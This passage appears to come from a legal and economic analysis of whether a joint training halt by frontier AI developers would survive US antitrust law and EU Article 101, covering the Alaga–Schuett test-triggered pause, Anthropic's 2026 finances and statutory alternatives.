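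Others give the chilling effect less weight than Felstead does. One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce conceded that legal risk might deter useful cooperation, but saw "little reason to clutter the law with bespoke exceptions". Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, finds more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A comment to the federal agencies published by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University argues that courts should ordinarily judge coordination on safety testing under the rule of reason. These views are persuasive about shared tests and incident reports, which Felstead also expects to survive antitrust scrutiny in most cases, but much less so about a joint halt, because it limits what the companies make.

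### The halt under Article 101

Article 101 would also apply, since the developers sell in Europe. What counts as the product matters less there, because the treaty expressly lists limits on technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. It was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on technical development.

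The halt would therefore probably be a restriction by object. The developers could argue, relying on *Cartes Bancaires* and later cases, that courts have no experience of halts for safety. They could add that the carmakers' agreement made cars dirtier, while theirs is meant to make AI safer. But this is an argument about purpose, and since the *Superleague* ruling a good purpose cannot take a restriction by object outside Article 101(1). The developers would then have to meet the four conditions of Article 101(3).

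The first condition requires an improvement in production or technical progress. Safer models might qualify, but a six-month halt in training does not by itself make models safer. The developers would have to show which tests they would finish and which faults they would fix during the halt, and how much this would reduce the risk.

The developers would have a better chance of meeting the second condition, a fair share for consumers, than the Dutch coal plants had, because a disaster that hits the whole population also hits the developers' customers. In a hypothetical case, the halt costs European customers €3 billion in delayed improvements and makes an AI disaster costing Europeans €2 trillion less likely. If customers would bear 40% of that damage, or €800 billion, they break even when the halt lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.375 percentage points. Society as a whole, which would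 bear the full €2 trillion, breaks even at 0.15 points. The burden of proof is on the developers, however, and nobody can estimate such a change in probability with much confidence.

Competition between the developers supports their case on the third condition, indispensability, because each can plausibly say that it would lose its customers if it stopped alone for six months. OpenAI's unilateral pauses weaken this argument, although the first lasted only two weeks. The developers would also have to explain why longer testing before each release, or a pause limited to dangerous models, would not be enough.

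The halt would probably fail the fourth condition. The four companies would still compete on price and service, but not on the next frontier model, which many customers care about most. As with the beef scheme, wider membership would make the halt more effective but leave less competition.

### A pause triggered by a failed test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a narrower scheme in 2023. As Felstead sets it out, it has five steps:

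1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops work on similar models.
3. The other developers receive notice and also pause work on similar models. None of them publishes related research.
4. The developers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

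If the four developers adopted this in place of a fixed halt, they could train as much as they liked until a model failed. Each developer's promise to stop its own failing model resembles a product standard, because any model that passes can go ahead, but the promise to stop when a rival's model fails is closer to an output restriction.

Most of the pauses would come from that second promise. Suppose each of the four developers has a 10% chance of failing in any half-year, and all four build similar models. A developer responsible only for its own failures would pause in one half-year out of ten. Under the scheme, it would pause whenever at least one of the four failed, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. About seven in ten of its pauses would follow failures by rivals alone.

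The scheme arguably needs every developer to halt when one fails a test. A developer that must stop alone has a strong incentive to choose easy tests or keep quiet about the result. If everyone stops, a developer that fails loses less ground, so testing honestly is less risky. But this also weakens a careless developer's incentive to build a safe model.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a joint halt, and Felstead ranks the legal risk of each. A voluntary pause under public pressure carries little risk because the developers have made no agreement. A contract among the developers carries a considerable risk of per se condemnation. In another version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests all the models and tells everyone when to stop. Felstead thinks this gives the developers at least an arguable case for the rule of reason, especially if the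 tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion. However, one company's failure on the tests would still stop another company's work. The remaining version is a legal requirement to pause, which raises no antitrust problem.

A trigger that halts training only when a model fails a safety test would help more in Europe. Each pause would be tied to a specific danger, so it would be easier to show that the pause is indispensable, and developers would keep competing at the frontier as long as no model failed. They would still have to justify halting training of a model that had passed its own tests.

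### Would a halt save the developers money?

Law360 reported the charge of "moat-digging", but there is also a suspicion that a halt would relieve the companies of costs they can't afford. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has described training and serving models as "a really big upfront cost", and R&D World noted that Anthropic raised the idea of a pause while preparing a share offering to obtain more capital.

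Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November 2026 allows a test of this for one company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. That was 58% of revenue, up from 48%. About half of it went to computing power bought under short-term commitments, which Anthropic said costs significantly more than its long-term supply.

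Those figures combine the cost of training with the cost of serving customers. If a fifth of the bill, about $2 billion a quarter, paid for training runs above the threshold, and Anthropic could cancel that much short-term computing, a halt would turn the operating loss into a profit. Postponing the runs until cheaper capacity arrives would save less. If short-term computing costs 50% more than long-term, runs that cost $2 billion now would cost about $1.3 billion later.

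So the suspicion isn't absurd, but Anthropic doesn't look distressed. The quarter's costs included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, and without them the company would have made an operating profit. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover quarterly losses of $567 million for more than 60 years.

Anthropic would also gain more from using the freed computing power to serve customers than from cancelling it. In the third quarter it took in $1.72 for each dollar it spent on computing. If it moved the $2 billion to serving customers at the same rate of return, it would take in another $3.4 billion a quarter. This assumes that customers want that much more at current prices, which is plausible because its revenue had just grown by 47% in three months.

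A halt might also keep prices up. Nolan reports that price reductions, made partly with new model versions and partly through contract discounts, cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. If developers tend to cut prices when they release new models, a halt would delay some of those cuts. This is a better reason for suspicion than the operating loss, and it fits the ordinary theory of a cartel, which doesn't require its members to be in financial trouble.

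The long-term commitments make a halt less attractive. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, roughly six times its available funds, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It will owe most of this whether or not it trains new models, much as the steelworks owed its interest, so it needs revenue to keep growing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the original October filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it develops AI that improves itself. A joint halt would delay that plan, but it would also delay the other three developers.

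Anthropic could well gain from a halt over six months but might lose over several years. The other three developers' finances may be quite different. These financial incentives would not decide a case under Section 1, where motives count for little. They matter more to a legislature or agency deciding whether to let the companies set the terms themselves.

### What a statute or a supervised order would change

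A law that required the halt would remove the antitrust problem. Laws that only permit cooperation would give less protection, and some would not cover the halt at all.

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This American statute requires courts to judge certain joint research and production ventures under the rule of reason. It also limits damages to the plaintiffs' actual loss if the companies notify the government. Felstead reads the Act as excluding agreements that restrict output, so he proposes an exception for restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

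The amendment would remove the threat of per se condemnation and treble damages. But the Act requires courts to consider factors that affect *competition*, so unless Congress also told them to consider safety, the halt could still fail the rule of reason.

Another template is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for providing or exchanging "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk". The exemption would clearly protect the notice in the Alaga and Schuett scheme that a model had failed, but it would be hard to read "assistance" as covering a rival's promise to stop training.

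A business review letter from the Justice Department offers a lighter form of supervision. Singh recommends one for Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic withheld a powerful model from the public and gave more than 40 companies access to it so that they could find and repair security flaws. The department could examine whether the security reasons for restricting output are sound and whether the restriction goes further than necessary. Singh has some grounds for wanting an outside check, since OpenAI at first held back its GPT-2 model as potentially too dangerous, and the large-scale harm it feared did not follow the model's release. The department issued several such letters quickly during the pandemic, but those projects were meant to increase supply, so they are a weak precedent for a halt.

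A supervised order would go further. Congress could set the standard and let an agency choose the threshold, inspect the data centres and end the halt. A state could try something similar if it actively supervised the halt. Article 101 would not apply to a halt that the law required.

Customers would wait just as long for better models under an order as under the contract. But a public body would choose the threshold and the end date, so the four developers could not extend the halt to keep profiting from it. An order could also bind a fifth developer that refused to sign the contract. It would not reach a foreign developer that sold nothing in the United States, so a rival of that kind that was four months behind when the halt began could still be two months ahead when it ended.
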